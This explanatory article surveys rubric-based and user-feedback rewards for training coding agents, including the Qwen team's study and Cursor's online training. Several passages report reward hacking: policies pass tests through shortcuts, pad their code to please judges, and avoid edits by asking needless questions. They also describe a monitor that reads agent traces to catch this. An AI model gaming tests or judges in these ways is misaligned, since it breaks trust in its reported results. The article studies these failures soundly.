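*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a middle ground between verifiable rewards and preferences. As with a hand-written reward function, anyone can read and correct the criteria, and nobody has to collect preference pairs first. But a neural network still decides whether a response meets the criteria, so a policy can exploit the network's mistakes. If a program can check the only criterion, such as passing the tests, the formula reduces to a verifiable reward.

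### A rubric for `average_pass`

Here is a possible rubric for the exam-score function, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential).

| Criterion | Weight | Who or what can check it | Clear version | Convoluted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all four tests | 3 | a program | yes | yes |
| Has a line explaining what it does | 1 | a program | yes | no |
| Names show what the values mean | 2 | a judge | yes | no |
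| Checks whether anybody passed, not whether the total is zero | 2 | a judge | yes | no |
| Is easy to follow on a first reading | 2 | a judge | yes | no |

The clear version scores 10/10 = 1 and the convoluted one 3/10 = 0.3, whereas the tests alone gave both the same reward. A judge is needed to confirm that the explanatory line is true, since a program can only confirm that it exists. Two judges would probably agree on the fourth criterion because it describes a specific fault, but the fifth depends almost entirely on the judge's taste.

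Developers can combine tests and judgement in one rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on some criteria. For others, the judge only extracts the relevant answer from the response, and a program scores it.

Some preferences don't fit in any row of the table. A reviewer might accept a shorter function that is slightly harder to follow, without being able to say how much harder would be too much. A choice between two functions records the result of that trade-off even if the reviewer can't explain it, but the writer of a rubric has to think of each criterion and set its weight in advance. This rubric has no row for the pass mark of 50 written into both functions, which a maintainer might care about more than the names.

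Adding up points also discards information. A function with good names and tangled logic gets the same score as one with bad names and clear logic. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead borrow a method from exam statistics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Their model estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones, then infers a response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts.

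### What rubrics add to a judge

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, then used these rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy did best when the judge model was given the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with using a judge that gave such scores without a rubric. The 31% may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers.

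A smaller experiment separated the rubric's effect from that of the reference answer, a good answer that the rubric's author could consult.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

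Giving the judge a rubric written without the reference answer worked barely better than giving it the reference answer alone. Using both worked best, and with both, rubrics written by models were about as useful as those written by people. A generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

None of the alternatives in the table is a reward model trained on preferences, so the study doesn't show that rubrics beat RLHF. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) make the nearest comparison for code in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to write rubrics and another to predict directly whether a change to a project was correct, and the rubrics were much better at picking out working changes. But the second copy had learned from test results, not from people's choices. Raghavendra and colleagues also cite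 a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues titled *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

In Raghavendra and colleagues' main method, an agent explores the project before writing the rubric. The criteria cover which files a code change touches, whether it does what the task asks, whether it avoids cheating and needless rewriting, and how the code should behave when it runs. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the researchers generated 16 changes and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows how often the chosen change passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

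| Way of choosing | Changes by Qwen3-32B | Changes by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A model's direct verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics also marked down some changes that passed the hidden tests. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because a function didn't receive an object it needed. The agent's change stopped the crash by returning an empty box whenever the object was missing, but it didn't supply the object. GPT-5 reviewed the criticisms of passing changes and classed 54% as useful, mostly because the change had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included requirements for one particular fix. A policy trained on this reward would learn to meet those requirements too, but Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics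 only to choose among finished changes.

Rubrics can also grade how an agent works. The criteria in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) include whether the agent looks in the right files and avoids repeating useless checks. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives similar feedback without a judge. Its reward rises when the agent first opens a relevant file or gets a target test to pass, and falls when the agent breaks something that worked. It adapts the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), so an agent gains nothing by breaking and repairing the same feature. However, it also gives credit for the steps before each gain, which their theorem doesn't cover.

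The reward for Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, depended on written rubrics, preference data and tasks with checkable answers. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained the model on preference data so that it could act as a judge. One copy of K2 then wrote responses, and another compared them in pairs using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and relevance. Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgements would improve along with the policy.

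### The Qwen team's four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that coding agents can now produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can check them. A good reward, in its view, has to meet three demands:

- *scalability*: it is cheap enough to compute for the huge number of responses in training
- *faithfulness*: it reflects what the user wants
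- *robustness*: it stays accurate on unusual responses and when a policy trains hard against it

Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges also scale and are more faithful to what users want, but policies learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are both faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team tried four kinds of reward, each for a different type of task.

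The first was test suites, for repairing and extending existing software. Some tasks were unusable. One description was just "do-while loop", but the tests also required features it never mentioned. The team had an agent filter out tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

A larger problem was that policies found shortcuts that passed the tests without solving the problem as intended. The team added a monitor that reads the record of an agent's work and reduces the reward for suspicious steps. During training, another agent looked for new kinds of shortcut, which the team added to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and its first row is the sum of the other two.

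| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored policy did worse on the tests, although it solved far more tasks legitimately. The monitor's labels also determined what counted as a shortcut, so the last row includes any shortcuts it missed.

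For websites, the rubrics averaged 26 criteria, covering functions, content, appearance and layout. A judge that saw the code and screenshots ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual pairs of websites, and training uses individual verdicts. Policies also learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

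The team therefore built a judge that tries out the website. A model plans clicks and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a browser, and the judge scores recordings of the result. Policies trained with this judge got better test scores, and their code stayed about the same length. When the judge picked the best of four responses for use as training examples, a model's score in an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

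The third reward came from users. The team collected about 125,000 conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each user message as approving, disapproving or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of the messages were approving, 20.0% disapproving and 76.6% neutral. The neutral share was high because satisfied users usually move on to the next request.

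The team then fine-tuned a model with a method related to DPO that needs only examples labelled good or bad, not pairs. The model solved 28.1% of tasks on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a baseline trained to imitate all the assistant's work in the same conversations. The gain on the public SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 54.2% to 59.8%. In a separate test, discarding the work that users had criticised made the model worse than the baseline, so even rejected work contained something useful to imitate.

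The team decided against training a reward model on this feedback because it would be a fixed, simplified copy of what users want, which a stronger policy would exploit. Gao and colleagues' results make that worry reasonable, but the team's experiments compared only ways of fine-tuning, so they don't show that a reward model would have done worse.

For the fourth type of task, writing a whole project from a description, the team used an agent as the inspector. It turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the project an overall score. Early versions read the code without running it, repaired faults before grading them, or excused failed tests. As the instructions became more detailed over four revisions, the share of cases in which the inspector picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fifth, longer set of rules reduced it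 to 59.6%.

Here the team used the scores to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 projects that the inspector had rated highly scored 23.5 on the final test, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training on all 19,050 projects gave 24.8, so doubling the data helped slightly more than selecting projects by rating.

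### Can a fixed reward stay adequate?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its experiments are consistent with this but don't test it directly. In the run without a monitor, the share of tasks solved legitimately fell sharply late in training while the policy kept passing tests. But the team compared this run only with one whose monitor it kept updating. A direct test would also include a monitor that was never updated, which might have prevented the decline.

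As worded, the claim is also too broad. A reward of 1 for winning at chess doesn't become less accurate as the player improves, because winning is the whole goal. Rewards become less accurate when they leave out something people want and a stronger policy finds ways to exploit the omission. The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide in every case whether another program behaves as intended, but this doesn't imply that a given reward gets worse as policies get better.

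Even an accurate reward stops being useful once every attempt gets full marks, though, and developers then need harder tasks or stricter criteria.

Changing the reward during training carries its own risks. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria fixed and has a language model revise a second set as training proceeds. The instructions given to this model include a warning that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. They also include an example of a criterion that needs tightening because it is meant to reward wit but a policy can satisfy it with sarcasm.

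### Sums, gates and separate rewards

Developers who want both working and well-written code have to combine several signals into one number. A fixed weighted sum is a common choice, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey that also finds that rewards based on running the code still dominate. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to research and write reports, uses

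0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

A weighted sum can rank a faulty program above a working one, and so can Robeyns and Aitchison's reward. If the clear version of `average_pass` lacked its check for "nobody passed", it would fail the tests and the fourth criterion in the rubric above, but it would still earn 5 points out of 10 for its explanatory line, good names and simple logic. The convoluted version, which works, earns 3.

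A *gate* prevents this by setting the reward to the rubric score if the code passes every test and to 0 otherwise. Another solution is to keep the sum but give the tests more weight than all the other criteria combined, for instance 8 points when the others add up to 7.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Gate | Sum with 8 points for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear version | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Convoluted version | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
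| Clear version that crashes when nobody passed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, chose their weights in the second way. A correct repair earns 3 points. The other parts of the reward, which are mainly for writing tests that catch faulty repairs, can add at most 2.1 points or subtract at most 0.5. The worst correct attempt therefore gets 2.5 points and the best incorrect one gets 2.1.

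The gate and the heavier weight differ most on hard tasks. If every attempt fails, a gate gives the policy nothing to learn from, just as an all-or-nothing test reward would. The weighted sum still ranks the attempts, so training can reward progress, but it may also make elegant broken code more likely. A gate also makes mistakes in the tests more harmful. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tests that reject correct solutions, and a gate would give those solutions no reward, however good they were.

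Developers can also use different rewards for different tasks, as DeepSeek did for R1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either reward alone. Developers who separate rewards this way don't have to decide how much elegance should count relative to correctness, but only when each task needs one kind of judgement, and most programming needs both.

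### Training on what users accept

Some companies that make coding tools train directly on their users' behaviour. The simplest signal is whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source example, pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while waiting ten seconds or typing something else counts as rejection. Training uses this result as the reward, without a reward model.

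Cursor has used this kind of training for Tab, the part of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next change. According to Plushcap's *Online RL for Cursor Tab*, a summary of Cursor's post, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (1.28 × 0.79 = 1.01). Users benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

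Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on people's everyday use, and can release a new version every five hours. According to Cursor's own results, reported by daily.dev, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better sign of quality than whether the user pressed a key to accept it, because the user has had time to find fault with it.

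Companies want such data partly because finished work doesn't show how people produced it. GitHub first trained its edit-suggestion model on pull requests, the completed changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model, so GitHub needed examples of people editing in real time.

Acceptances and edits are easy to collect in large numbers, and they come from people with a stake in the result. But a rater deliberately compares two responses to the same request, while a user usually sees only one and decides whether it is good enough for now. Users may ignore a good suggestion because they are thinking about something else, or accept a poor one because it is quicker to fix than to retype. They also decide within seconds or days, but code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for months.

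The policy also influences which behaviour gets judged. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 3p − (1 − p) on average, so the policy should make one only when p is above 25%. Users may want an editor to hold back in this way, but the same incentive can be harmful in an agent. Cursor found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A rater who saw the question next to an attempted edit could have preferred the edit.
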